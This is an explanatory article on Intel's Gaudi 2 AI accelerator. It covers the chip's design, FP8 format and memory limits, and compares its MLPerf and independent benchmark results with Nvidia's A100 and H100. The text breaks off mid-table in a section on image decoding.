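# Intel's Gaudi 2 AI accelerator: design, MLPerf results and cloud adoption

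## What is Gaudi 2, and how does it work?

Gaudi 2 is an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running neural networks much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Intel's Israeli subsidiary Habana Labs designed it and launched it in May 2022 as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI services.

Training and running a model put different loads on a chip. In training, a computer passes batches of examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of this work is matrix multiplication. Large models need many chips, which must exchange results after every batch, so the links between chips also affect training speed. Running a finished model is called inference. For a language model it has two phases, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyze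 separately in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once in large multiplications, and the speed of its arithmetic sets the limit. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Memory speed limits this phase because the chip must fetch all the weights for every token but does very little computation with each weight.

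### Habana, Intel and the rivals

Habana Labs was founded in 2016. Intel bought it for $2 billion in December 2019, according to The Next Platform's *Intel Pits New Gaudi2 AI Training Engine Against Nvidia GPUs*, three years after paying $350 million for Nervana Systems, another AI chip company. Habana had introduced its first-generation Gaudi training chip in the summer of 2019, and Amazon rents it out in its DL1 instances.

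For Gaudi 2, the company kept the architecture but moved from a 16-nanometer to a 7-nanometer manufacturing process, which fits more circuitry into the same area. According to the launch announcement from Habana Labs (2022), this made room for 24 programmable cores, up from 8, and three times the memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC, not Intel, makes the chip.

Habana compared Gaudi 2 with Nvidia's A100, which is also made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process and has roughly the same die size. The H100 was a tougher competitor. Nvidia had announced it two months before Gaudi 2 and planned to ship it in the third quarter of 2022. Intel has since released Gaudi 3. Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance Optimization and Comparative Analysis of Generative AI Models on Advanced Accelerators* that each of the three Gaudi generations added memory and cores.

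### A transformer layer on the chip

A language model is a stack of transformer layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Gaudi 2 divides the work of each layer between two matrix engines (MMEs), which do only matrix multiplication, and 24 tensor processor cores (TPCs), which do everything else.

Every token enters the layer as a list of numbers. The matrix engines multiply these lists by three weight matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. They then multiply queries by keys to get a score for every pair of tokens, which measures how much one token bears on another. The TPCs then apply softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so that each row adds up to one. The matrix engines use these scores to average the values, and multiply the result by another weight matrix. The TPCs add this result to the layer's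 original input and normalize it, rescaling the numbers to a standard spread. In the second half of the layer, the matrix engines multiply by a larger matrix, and the TPCs pass each number through a simple curve called an activation function. The matrix engines then multiply back down to the original size, and the TPCs add and normalize again.

The matrix engine is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. One matrix streams in from the side and the other from the top. Each cell computes one entry of the result by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products to a running total, which it holds until the entry is complete. Two such grids perform 131,072 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick. Counting each step as two operations, the chip's peak of 432 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format, implies a clock of about 1.65 GHz.

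Nvidia's GPUs spread the same work over many small grids. Habana Labs' *Habana Gaudi2 White Paper* (2022) argues for large grids because they need fewer inputs. A single 256-by-256 grid needs 512 new numbers per tick, while 256 grids of 16 by 16, with the same total arithmetic, need 8,192. However, a small or thin matrix leaves many cells of a large grid idle. Gaudi 2 reduces this waste by regrouping its cells, for example into one grid of 512 by 256 or of 1,024 by 128. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Debunking the CUDA Myth Towards GPU-based AI Systems*, found that regrouping raised the share of cells at work by up to 15 percent over a fixed grid. Habana claimed full use of the multipliers on matrices as small as 1,024 by 1,024, but Kim and colleagues measured only 35 to 57 percent at that size in FP8, an 8-bit format. The H100 reached about 12 percent at best, so Gaudi 2 does have an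 advantage on small matrices, though Habana's claim was too strong.

A TPC is closer to an ordinary processor. Each of its vector instructions works on 256 bytes, or 128 BF16 numbers, and programmers can write their own routines for it in a variant of C. They can use the matrix engines only through SynapseAI, Habana's software, which compiles models written in PyTorch, the standard programming framework, to run on both kinds of circuit. By default, SynapseAI collects PyTorch operations into a graph until the program needs an actual value, then compiles the whole graph together, instead of executing each operation as it arrives. This lets the compiler fuse neighboring steps into one TPC routine, choose a shape for the matrix grid and decide where to store data. Users cannot change these decisions or switch particular optimizations on or off, which Lee and colleagues regret.

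The compiler's most important task is to keep the matrix engines and the TPCs busy at the same time. It cuts an operation into slices, so that the TPCs can apply softmax to the first slice of scores while the matrix engines compute the second. The slices pass between them through 48 MB of fast on-chip memory. If a stretch of work needs 6 milliseconds on the matrix engines and 4 on the TPCs, running one after the other takes 10 milliseconds. Cutting the work into four equal slices reduces that to 7, because only the last slice of TPC work is left when the matrix engines finish. More slices bring the total closer to 6 milliseconds, but it can't be shorter than the time the slower engine needs. If the TPC work grew to 12 milliseconds, the total would be at least 12, and the matrix engines would be idle at least half the time.

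On first-generation Gaudi, the slower engine was usually the TPCs. In *Benchmarking and In-depth Performance Study of Large Language Models on Habana Gaudi*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran identical matrix multiplications on both engines. With matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, the matrix engine took 338 milliseconds and the TPCs took 2,248. Across the sizes tested, the TPCs were up to 7 times slower. This gap matters when a step that only the TPCs can do involves a comparable amount of arithmetic, as softmax does on long texts, because the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. In a transformer layer with 2,048-token inputs, softmax took more than 80 percent of the running time, and the matrix engine was repeatedly idle. When the team replaced softmax with two approximations that rely mostly on matrix multiplication, the layer ran six times faster with one and twice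 as fast with the other. In the slower case, the compiler had failed to overlap independent calculations.

These timings do not apply to Gaudi 2, which has three times as many TPCs, of a newer design. But its matrix engines are still much faster than its TPCs, with a BF16 peak of 432 TFLOPS compared with 11, a ratio of 39 to 1. On both the A100 and the H100, the corresponding ratio is 7 or 8 to 1. The H100 also has separate circuits that compute exponentials while its matrix units multiply. Gaudi 2 has no such circuits, and Kim and colleagues identify exponentials as the main reason its decoding slows on long texts. The chip has a lookup table that could serve in place of those circuits, but in 2025 Habana's software still did not let users program it.

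### Specifications

The table compares Gaudi 2 with its predecessor and with the versions of Nvidia's chips that go into eight-chip servers. Gaudi 2's power and memory figures come from a datasheet, Habana Labs' *Intel Gaudi2 AI Accelerator HL-225H Mezzanine Card* (2023), and its peak speeds come from Intel's Gaudi 3 white paper (2025). The datasheet lists 600 watts, though The Next Platform reported 650 at launch. The Next Platform's figures for first-generation Gaudi agree with those in *GFormer* (2024), a study of transformers on that chip.

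| | First-generation Gaudi | Gaudi 2 | Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 16 nm | TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 4N |
| Matrix units | 1 matrix engine | 2 matrix engines | Tensor Cores | Tensor Cores |
| TPCs | 8 | 24 | none | none |
| Peak BF16, matrix (TFLOPS) | – | 432 | 312 | 989 |
| Peak BF16, other work (TFLOPS) | – | 11 | 39 | 134 |
| Peak FP8, matrix (TFLOPS) | no FP8 | 865 | no FP8 | 1,990 |
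| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GB HBM2 | 96 GB HBM2e | 80 GB HBM2e | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 TB/s | 2.45 TB/s | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 24 MB | 48 MB | 40 MB | – |
| Links to other chips | 10 × 100 Gb/s Ethernet | 24 × 100 Gb/s Ethernet | NVLink, 600 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 350 W | 600 W | 400 W | 700 W |

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's peak FP8 speed as 3,958 TFLOPS, but that figure applies only with sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero when the weights contain zeros in a set pattern. Few language models use sparsity, and Gaudi 2 does not support it. Without it, the H100's FP8 peak is half as high, and Kim and colleagues put it at 1,990 TFLOPS. The BF16 peak of 989 TFLOPS, which *SGEMM-cube* (2025) also uses, is likewise without sparsity.

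Compared with Nvidia's specifications for the A100, Gaudi 2 has 38 percent more matrix speed and 20 percent more memory, and draws up to 50 percent more power. The H100 has 2.3 times Gaudi 2's matrix speed but only 1.4 times its memory bandwidth, and it has less memory. Based on these numbers, Gaudi 2 should trail the H100 most in training and prefill, and least in decode.

The 24 Ethernet ports are built into the chip itself, so a server needs no separate network cards to connect its accelerators. The ports use RoCE, which lets chips read and write each other's memory directly over ordinary Ethernet. In a standard server with eight chips, each chip uses 21 ports to connect to the other seven, with three ports for each, and the remaining three lead out of the server. Both Habana's white paper and Intel's *The Habana Gaudi2 Processor for Deep Learning* give this split. Together, the eight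 chips have 24 outward ports, which provide 2.4 terabits a second to the rest of a cluster, and customers can connect them with switches from any Ethernet supplier.

The eight chips in a server are wired directly to one another, so any two share only three links, or 300 gigabits a second, whatever the other six are doing. Each chip can use all 21 of its internal ports at once when all eight exchange data, as they do in training, but a model that occupies only two chips cannot use 18 of those 21. Nvidia's servers route the traffic through a switch, so two GPUs can use the full bandwidth of their links. Comparisons that give Gaudi 2 the same 600 GB/s as the A100 also count the three ports that lead outside the server. Within the server, the figure is 525 GB/s, counting both directions.

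Gaudi 2 also has eight media decoders, which first-generation Gaudi lacked. Photographs and video reach a data center compressed, and the server's main processor normally decompresses them before the accelerator can start. If the processor cannot keep up, the accelerator has to wait. Gaudi 2's decoders decompress JPEG images and H.264, HEVC and VP9 video on the chip and carry out the image transformations that a model needs. This helps in training models such as BridgeTower that take in images and text together. At launch, Intel advertised the decoders as a way to reduce the load on the main processor. They no longer distinguish Gaudi 2, since the H100 has seven decoders for video and seven for JPEG.

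### How its FP8 differs from Nvidia's

An FP8 number takes up one byte, half as much as a BF16 number, and the matrix engines process it twice as fast. Habana later used FP8 to speed up GPT-3 training in MLPerf, the industry's public benchmark. Because FP8 has so few bits, details of the format affect accuracy, and Gaudi 2's version differs from Nvidia's in three of them.

One difference is that Gaudi 2's format covers a smaller range than Nvidia's. The usual format for inference is E4M3, which has a sign bit, four bits for an exponent e and three for a fraction m. Apart from the very smallest numbers, its value is (1 + m/8) × 2^(e − 7). Gaudi 2 follows the IEEE standard for floating-point numbers and reserves the top exponent, 15, for infinity and invalid results. Its largest number has e = 14 and m = 7, or 1.875 × 128 = 240. Nvidia reserves only one bit pattern at the top, so its largest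 number has e = 15 and m = 6, or 1.75 × 256 = 448. To fit a matrix into the limited range, software divides it by a scaling factor before conversion and multiplies by the same factor afterward. On Gaudi 2 the factor has to be almost twice as large to fit the same matrix, which pushes more of the small values toward zero.

Lee, Markovich-Golan and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Inference of LLMs using FP8 on the Intel Gaudi*, a joint report by the Korean company NAVER Cloud and Habana, explain that Gaudi 2 can apply four FP8 scaling factors with almost no extra computation: 1/256, 1/16, 1 and 16. All are powers of two, so the chip can shift the exponent instead of multiplying, provided that one factor covers the whole matrix. Software may choose any other factor, but the chip must then do the multiplication. On matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, Gaudi 2 reached 851 TFLOPS with the four built-in factors,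 801 with an arbitrary factor for the whole matrix, and 760 with separate factors for each row. Gaudi 3 raised the maximum FP8 value to 448 and accepts any power of two from 2^−32 to 2^31 as a scaling factor.

Gaudi 2 has the advantage in the third detail, accumulation. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of small products, and if the running total has too few bits, later additions are lost to rounding. Gaudi 2 always keeps the total in 32 bits. According to Kim and colleagues, the H100 keeps it in 14 and needs extra steps for more precision. With separate factors for each row and 32-bit totals, the H100 reached 396 TFLOPS on the largest matrices they tested, compared with 1,123 in its fast mode.

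According to the summary of the NAVER and Habana report, FP8 reduces accuracy by less than 1 percent, but the report's tables show larger losses for some models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored within half a percent of its BF16 result once the scaling factors were properly set. Llama 3 8B lost about 2 percent and the older Llama 2 7B about 6. Large models tolerate FP8 well, but the accuracy of small ones is worth checking.

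### What the memory allows: a worked example

Memory bandwidth limits how fast Gaudi 2 can generate text for a single user. A model with 70 billion weights in FP8 occupies 70 GB, and the chip must read all of the weights for each new token. At 2.45 TB/s this takes about 29 milliseconds, so Gaudi 2 cannot produce more than about 35 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, 140 billion operations in all, which the matrix engines could finish in under 0.2 milliseconds at full speed. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, but its speed here is also limited by memory bandwidth. It reads the same weights at 3.35 TB/s in about 21 milliseconds, for a ceiling of 48 tokens a second.

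Measurements support the estimate. Lee and colleagues at NAVER and Habana ran Llama 3.1 70B on a single Gaudi 2 for eight users at once and recorded 32.8 TFLOPS on short texts. At 140 billion operations per token, that is about 234 tokens a second, or 29 for each user.

Serving eight users takes little more time than serving one because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Memory limits the number of users. The chip stores a key and a value in each layer for every token of every conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama 3.1 70B, this cache takes 164 kilobytes per token at one byte per number, and twice that in BF16. After the weights are loaded, Gaudi 2 has 26 GB left for the cache and the H100 has 10 GB. At one byte per number, that is enough for about 159,000 tokens on Gaudi 2 and 61,000 on the H100, though somewhat less in practice because other data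 also needs space. In the NAVER and Habana tests, batches with 131,000 tokens in total ran and batches with 262,000 did not fit, as expected with one byte per number.

The extra 16 GB therefore lets Gaudi 2 serve more simultaneous users or hold longer conversations, but it does not speed up any one conversation. With 4,096 tokens per conversation, Gaudi 2 has room for 38 users and the H100 for 14. If reading memory were the only limit on speed, Gaudi 2 would produce about 970 tokens a second in total and the H100 about 590, even though the H100's memory is faster. But with 32 users at that length, the same tests recorded 79.5 TFLOPS on Gaudi 2, or roughly 530 tokens a second, compared with the 860 or so that memory alone would have allowed. Some of the shortfall probably comes from softmax, which runs on the TPCs and takes up a larger share of the work as the text gets longer.

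## How did it score against Nvidia's A100 and H100 in MLPerf?

Gaudi 2 was faster than the A100 on almost every MLPerf test with results for both chips, but it never beat the H100. The H100's lead ranged from 9 percent on one inference test to more than threefold on the largest training test.

MLPerf is a family of public benchmarks that began in 2018. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies submit results under common rules, and the industry consortium MLCommons publishes them, usually twice a year for each suite.

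### How MLPerf works

The training suite measures time to train, the minutes a system needs to bring a given model to a target quality. For ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the target is 75.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet images. For BERT, an early language model, it is 72 percent accuracy at guessing hidden words in a text. Training times vary from run to run, so entrants repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, the averages are still uncertain by roughly 2.5 percent on image tests and 5 percent on the others.

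The inference suite measures how fast a system runs a trained model. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) defines four scenarios, and Intel entered Gaudi 2 in two of them, offline and server. In the offline scenario, the system has all the requests from the start and can group them in whatever way is fastest. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times and the system must answer each within a time limit, which leaves little time to collect them into large groups. The server score is the highest rate of requests the system can handle while meeting that limit.

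In the closed division of each suite, all entrants use the same model, while the open division lets them change it. Each result also has an availability category. "Available" systems contain only parts that customers can buy or rent in the cloud, and "preview" systems must qualify as available by the next round. Research and internal systems have a separate category. Submissions go through a month of peer review before publication.

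Companies decide which tests to enter and how many chips to use, so the published times can differ enormously. AIwire's *The Mainstreaming of MLPerf* (2022) reported that a Google system with 4,096 chips finished in 0.191 minutes in the ResNet-50 results of June 2022. Gaudi 2 took 18 minutes with eight chips. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* therefore require anyone comparing results to identify differences in chip count, division and category, and to say whether MLCommons has verified each figure.

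### The training rounds

The table shows Gaudi 2's main training results beside comparable Nvidia ones. The last column adjusts for the number of chips, so a value of 2 means each Nvidia chip did twice as much work per minute as a Gaudi 2.

| Round | Test | Gaudi 2 | Nvidia | Nvidia's speed per chip (Gaudi 2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | ResNet-50 | 18 min, 8 chips | A100: almost 30 min, 8 chips | 0.64 |
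| June 2022 | BERT | 17 min, 8 chips | A100: about 18 min, 8 chips | 0.93 |
| November 2022 | ResNet-50 | 8 chips | H100 (preview): 8 chips | 1.11 |
| November 2022 | BERT | BF16, 8 chips | H100 (preview): FP8, 8 chips | 1.59 |
| June 2023 | ResNet-50 | 16.5 min, 8 chips | H100: 13.5 min, 8 chips | 1.2 |
| June 2023 | 3D U-Net | 20.5 min, 8 chips | H100: 12.2 min, 8 chips | 1.7 |
| June 2023 | GPT-3 | 442.6 min, 256 chips | H100: 44.8 min, 768 chips | 3.3 |
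| November 2023 | GPT-3 | 153.58 min, 384 chips | H100: about 41 min, 768 chips | 1.9 |
| November 2023 | Stable Diffusion | 20.2 min, 64 chips | H100: 10.02 min, 64 chips | 2.0 |
| June 2024 | GPT-3 | 66.9 min, 1,024 chips | H100: 3.4 min, 11,616 chips | 1.7 |
| June 2024 | Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 78.1 min, 8 chips | H100: just over 28 min, 8 chips | 2.8 |

Habana had only ten days between the launch of Gaudi 2 and the deadline for the June 2022 round. VentureBeat reported that Habana therefore entered two of the eight tests and did not use FP8. The ResNet-50 and BERT times in the table come from Mayersen's *Intel says its Gaudi2 accelerator is more than a match*. On ResNet-50, Gaudi 2 needed 36 percent less time than Nvidia's own A100 entry. Some of that lead reflected Nvidia's training setup rather than its chip. The startup MosaicML trained the same network on A100s in 23.8 minutes,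 though in the open division.

The BERT result was closer to a tie. Gaudi 2 took 7 percent less time than Nvidia's entry, but each score had an uncertainty of about 5 percent. Gwennap, in *Gaudi2 Makes Impressive MLPerf Debut*, found that Gaudi 2 was slightly slower than the fastest A100 entry and used more power.

Habana Labs (2022) objected that some vendors tune their MLPerf entries in ways ordinary customers do not, such as using special data loaders and higher clock speeds. Habana had used its standard commercial software for its own submission, so it argued that customers could expect similar speeds from their own machines.

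The H100 first appeared in the November 2022 training round, in the preview category because customers could not yet get it. According to Habana Labs' *Habana Gaudi2 makes another performance leap on MLPerf benchmark*, the H100 was 11 percent faster than Gaudi 2 on ResNet-50 and 59 percent faster on BERT. On BERT, Nvidia used the FP8 number format while Habana still used BF16. Software updates had made Gaudi 2 about 10 percent faster on both tests since June.

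In June 2023, MLCommons added a test based on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Training it in full would take too long for a benchmark, so entrants start from a partly trained copy and continue until it reaches a set quality. This covers an estimated 0.4 percent of the full training according to *Nvidia Leads, Habana Challenges on MLPerf GPT-3 Benchmark* (2023), an EE Times article reposted by climateerinvest, or 1 percent according to Intel (2023). Even this partial training needs at least 64 chips.

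Silverton Consulting's *MLperf results show H100 v A100 and v Habana Gaudi2 GPUs* compares the entries from that round. The smaller of Intel's two GPT-3 systems, with 256 chips, took more than seven hours, against 45 minutes for 768 H100s. The results were much closer with eight chips each. The H100 was 1.2 times as fast on ResNet-50 and 1.7 times as fast on 3D U-Net, which outlines organs and tumors in medical scans. Gaudi 2 beat the A100 on all three tests with scores for both chips, according to Byrne's *MLPerf Benchmarks GPT Training Times*.

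For the November 2023 round, Intel switched on FP8 for GPT-3 and announced a training time of 153.58 minutes on 384 chips, down from 311. The speed slightly more than doubled, but FP8 at most doubles the speed of the matrix engines and does little to speed up the rest of the work, so other software improvements must have contributed. Intel's other entries that round still used BF16, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and the eight-chip runs of BERT (13.27 minutes) and ResNet-50 (15.92 minutes).

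Intel's performance page also lists figures under the heading MLPerf 3.1 that differ from those entries, including GPT-3 at 223.75 minutes on 256 chips and Stable Diffusion at 19.4 minutes. According to a footnote, both used the SynapseAI 1.13.0 release. The 384-chip time used a prelaunch version. The page's figures look like Intel's own later measurements rather than official scores, and MLCommons' guidelines would require the label "unverified" on any that it had not reviewed. They are not all better than the official results, since the times for BERT (15.01 minutes) and ResNet-50 (16.4 minutes) are slower.

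### Comparing systems of different sizes

In November 2023, 1,024 H100s trained Stable Diffusion in 2.47 minutes, about eight times faster than Gaudi 2, but Nvidia used 16 times as many chips. A fairer measure is chip-minutes, the number of chips multiplied by the minutes they ran. In June 2023, the GPT-3 benchmark took 256 × 442.6 = 113,306 chip-minutes on Gaudi 2 and 768 × 44.8 = 34,406 on the H100, so one H100 did the work of 3.3 Gaudi 2 chips by this measure.

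The result still overstates Gaudi 2's relative performance, because its cluster was only a third as large. In practice, doubling the number of chips cuts training time by less than half, so chip-minutes rise. Each chip in a larger cluster does less of the arithmetic, but exchanging results after every batch takes about as long or longer, so communication takes up more of the total time. Nvidia notes that pauses to check the model's accuracy also matter more at large scale.

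Measured in chip-minutes, the same chip can look much worse in a larger system. In the ResNet-50 results of June 2022, eight A100s needed about 225 chip-minutes. A system with 4,216 A100s finished in 0.319 minutes but needed 1,345 chip-minutes, about six times as many.

A second Intel entry from June 2023 reduces the mismatch. Training GPT-3 on 384 chips took 311 minutes, or 119,424 chip-minutes, 5 percent more chip-minutes than on 256 chips. Using this entry raises the H100's lead from a factor of 3.3 to 3.5. An IEEE Spectrum article reposted by StatNano (2023) put the lead at 3.6.

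By November 2023, Intel's 384-chip system needed only 384 × 153.58 = 58,975 chip-minutes. Nvidia reported that its runs with 512 and 768 H100s were both about 10 percent faster than in June. For 768 chips, that implies roughly 40.7 minutes, or 31,300 chip-minutes, which makes the H100 about 1.9 times as fast per chip. The 512-chip system is closer in size to Intel's and probably lost less time to communication, so using it would likely increase the H100's lead a little. The H100 also led by about a factor of two in Stable Diffusion, where both companies used 64 chips.

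Another IEEE Spectrum article, reposted by technology24foryou as *Google, Intel, Nvidia Battle in Generative AI Training* (2023), gives a very different figure for the same round. It puts Gaudi 2 at a little under one-third of the H100's speed per chip, even with FP8. The published times do not support this figure, which is close to the ratio from June, before Intel had enabled FP8.

The H100 was about 1.9 times as fast as Gaudi 2 on the GPT-3 test, although its peak matrix speed is 2.3 times as high. Nvidia reported 797 TFLOPS per H100, about 40 percent of its peak. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 420 TFLOPS per Gaudi 2, nearly half of its peak.

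Nvidia then increased its lead again through better software. In June 2024, Intel trained GPT-3 in 66.9 minutes on its largest system, 1,024 Gaudi 2 chips in its own developer cloud. That is 68,506 chip-minutes, 16 percent more than in November, as expected with a larger cluster. Nvidia used 11,616 H100s and finished in 3.4 minutes, or 39,494 chip-minutes. Gaudi 2 used 1.7 times as many, but this ratio greatly understates the H100's advantage because Nvidia's system was 11 times larger. Nvidia's 512-chip system finished in under an hour, so it used fewer than 30,720 chip-minutes, and Gaudi 2 used at least 2.2 times as many. This comparison favors Nvidia because its system was half the size of Intel's, but at equal sizes the H100 was probably still more than twice as fast.

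The other new result that month came from a fine-tuning test MLCommons had added, in which a trained model receives further training for a particular task. Entrants fine-tune Llama 2 70B with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Eight Gaudi 2 chips took 78.1 minutes, according to Wccftech, and eight H100s took just over 28. The H100s were about 2.8 times as fast, which is more than the gap in peak matrix speed, so something else slowed Gaudi 2 down. Software is a likely cause. Nvidia had written an FP8 version of the attention calculation, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, and this alone made its eight-chip system 15 percent faster.

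### Inference

Gaudi 2 came closest to the H100 in September 2023, on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. Futurum Group's *Intel Gaudi2* gives its scores as 78.58 requests a second in the server scenario and 84.08 offline. The H100 was 1.09 times as fast as Gaudi 2 in the server scenario and 1.28 times as fast offline, while Gaudi 2 was 2.4 and 2 times as fast as the A100. Intel used FP8 and still met the stricter of the test's two accuracy requirements, 99.9 percent of the original model's score. Byrne called the result the closest any company had come to overtaking Nvidia on any of the tests, in *Intel Gaudi2 Nears Nvidia H100 on LLMs*.

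The small gap fits the H100's modest 1.4-fold advantage in memory bandwidth, the limit on decoding speed.

The next results, in March 2024, were much less favorable to Gaudi 2. Intel reported 8,035 tokens a second offline and 6,287.5 in server mode on Llama 2 70B. On the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, Gaudi 2 produced 6.26 images a second offline and handled 6.25 requests a second in server mode. Wccftech put the H100's lead at up to 3.35 times in server mode and 2.76 times offline.

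Both figures exceed the H100's advantage in memory bandwidth and even in matrix speed, so software or the comparatively slow TPCs must account for some of the difference. Intel had run Llama through Text Generation Inference, an open-source program from Hugging Face, because many customers wanted to use it. This made the test more representative of what they would run, but it may have slowed Gaudi 2. The time limit also lowered Gaudi 2's score more than before. Its server score was 78 percent of its offline score on Llama, compared with 93 percent on GPT-J.

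### The "only benchmarked alternative"

Intel announced the March 2024 results with a headline calling Gaudi 2 the "only benchmarked alternative" to the H100 for generative AI, and in June it repeated the claim for "AI compute" in general. The claim was wrong by 2024, though it had been true of GPT-3 training a year earlier, when Google, Graphcore and AMD did not take part and Intel was the only company to challenge Nvidia.

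Google had entered the GPT-3 test in November 2023 with 4,096 of its TPU v5e chips. At the time, Intel acknowledged that three companies' accelerators had results but said only two were commercially available. However, VentureBeat reported that the TPU v5e had been generally available since August 29. Customers could only rent it from Google, but MLCommons counts cloud rental as "available". Intel had a better argument on speed, since Gaudi 2 was about three times as fast per chip as the TPU v5e. AIwire (2024) counted entries from Intel, AMD and Google in the June 2024 training round, so Intel's broader version of the claim was wrong when it appeared.

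The claim also depended heavily on other companies choosing not to compete. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, had consistently declined to take part. Amazon did not submit its Trainium chips either, and XPU.pub's *Nvidia and Google Train to Win* (2024) argues that staying out undermined its credibility. The missing results left buyers without a standard way to compare these companies' chips, but did not show that Gaudi 2 was the only alternative.

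The field of competitors has since grown. insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) covers an August 2024 round with new chips from all four companies. AMD did not submit to the training round that November, and the only AMD processor in it was a desktop graphics card entered by another company. By the November 2025 training round, AMD was making its own submission and publishing instructions for reproducing it, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reported a record diversity of systems.

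Gaudi 2 last appeared in MLPerf in the June 2024 training round, and its last inference results appear to be from March 2024. Intel did not enter the November 2024 training round. According to XPU.pub, this was because few customers bought Gaudi chips for training, so Intel had better uses for the engineers who would have tuned the entries. MLCommons then retired the GPT-3 test. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists Llama 3.1 405B as its 2025 replacement, for which Gaudi 2 has no score.

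## What did users and researchers measure outside MLPerf?

Three companies found that Gaudi 2 matched or beat the H100 on particular tasks, and it beat the A100 in most tests of large language models. Less common models often ran slower on it than on the A100 or did not run at all. Most of these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and several of the testers had business ties to Intel or used machines Intel provided.

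### Training language and image models

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, ran the best-controlled training comparison in late 2023. In *LLM Training and Inference with Intel Gaudi 2 AI Accelerators*, Venigalla and Khudia trained MPT, an open family of language models, with the same scripts on every chip. They used BF16, tuned the batch size for each chip and gave each the fastest attention routine available. Gaudi 2 averaged 240 TFLOPS, 1.22 times the 80 GB A100's 196. The H100 averaged 437, 1.8 times Gaudi 2's speed. This lead was smaller than the 2.3-fold lead the specifications suggest because Gaudi 2 reached 56 percent of its peak speed and the H100 only 44 percent.

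The 7-billion-weight model trained at 262 TFLOPS per chip on one server. On 160 chips, the speed fell only to 244 TFLOPS per chip, even though the total batch size stayed the same. Venigalla and Khudia also trained three models from scratch to check that the chip's arithmetic did not destabilize training. The largest averaged 61.9 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 60.0 percent for a Cerebras model of almost the same size trained on the same amount of text. Databricks, which wanted to offer its customers a choice of hardware, ran all its Gaudi 2 tests on Intel's own cloud.

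Stability AI reported a much better result in March 2024 after training the 2-billion-parameter version of its Stable Diffusion 3 model in BF16 on all three chips. The table combines figures from Stability AI's *Behind the Compute* and TechPowerUp's *Intel Gaudi2 Accelerator Beats NVIDIA H100 at Stable Diffusion 3 by 55%* (2024).

| Chips | Batch size per chip | Gaudi 2 (images/s) | H100 (images/s) | A100 (images/s) |
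|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 927 | 595 | 381 |
| 16 | 32 | 1,254 | – | – |
| 256 | 16 | 12,654 | – | 3,992 |

Each Gaudi 2 was 2.4 times as fast as each A100 on 16 chips and 3.2 times as fast on 256, where it processed 49.4 images a second and the A100 processed 15.6. The gap widened because the A100s lost a third of their speed per chip in the larger cluster, while Gaudi 2 lost 15 percent. The network between the A100 servers may explain part of their loss.

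The Nvidia chips probably ran well below their potential. Stability AI names the optimized attention routines it used on the A100 and Gaudi 2, but none for the H100. Its H100s were only 1.6 times as fast as its A100s, while Databricks found them 2.2 times as fast in training. At that ratio, the 16 H100s would have processed about 850 images a second, and Gaudi 2's lead would have shrunk from 56 percent to 9. The small batch may also have hurt the H100. Gaudi 2 ran 35 percent faster when the batch was doubled, so 16 images were too few to fully use even Gaudi 2, and the H100 needs more work to fill its faster matrix units.

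The H100 had been twice as fast as Gaudi 2 in MLPerf's Stable Diffusion test a few months earlier. Nvidia's engineers had tuned its H100 entry for that test, while Stability AI ran its own training code. MLPerf also used an older Stable Diffusion model built around a convolutional network. Version 3 is a transformer and spends more of its time on large matrix multiplications, which suit Gaudi 2. They also suit the H100, so tuning probably explains more of the reversal than the difference in models does. Stability AI was not a neutral tester, since it planned to offer Gaudi 2 in its own cloud service.

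Gaudi 2 compared less favorably with the A100 at generating images than at training. On the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3, the two chips were about equally fast in ordinary PyTorch, but the A100 was 40 percent faster with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained models. On the older SDXL, Gaudi 2 took 3.2 seconds per image, and the A100 took 3.6 seconds in PyTorch and 2.7 with TensorRT. TensorRT only runs trained models, so it could not have changed the training figures, although TechPowerUp presents it as a caveat to those too.

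Stability AI also trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on 256 Gaudi 2 chips, at 116,777 tokens a second. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so this is roughly 190 TFLOPS per chip, or 44 percent of peak. That is respectable for code not tuned for the chip, but Stability AI gave no Nvidia figure for comparison.

### Decoding images on the chip

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains a library for running them on Gaudi chips, reported in 2023 that Gaudi 2 had again beaten the H100. It fine-tuned the image-and-text model BridgeTower, which has 866 million weights, on eight chips of each kind. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Habana Gaudi Beats Nvidia's H100 in Visual-Language AI Models* lists the results, given here in samples per second.

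| How the server loaded images | Gaudi 2 | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the main training process | 601.5 | 336.5 | 227.5 |
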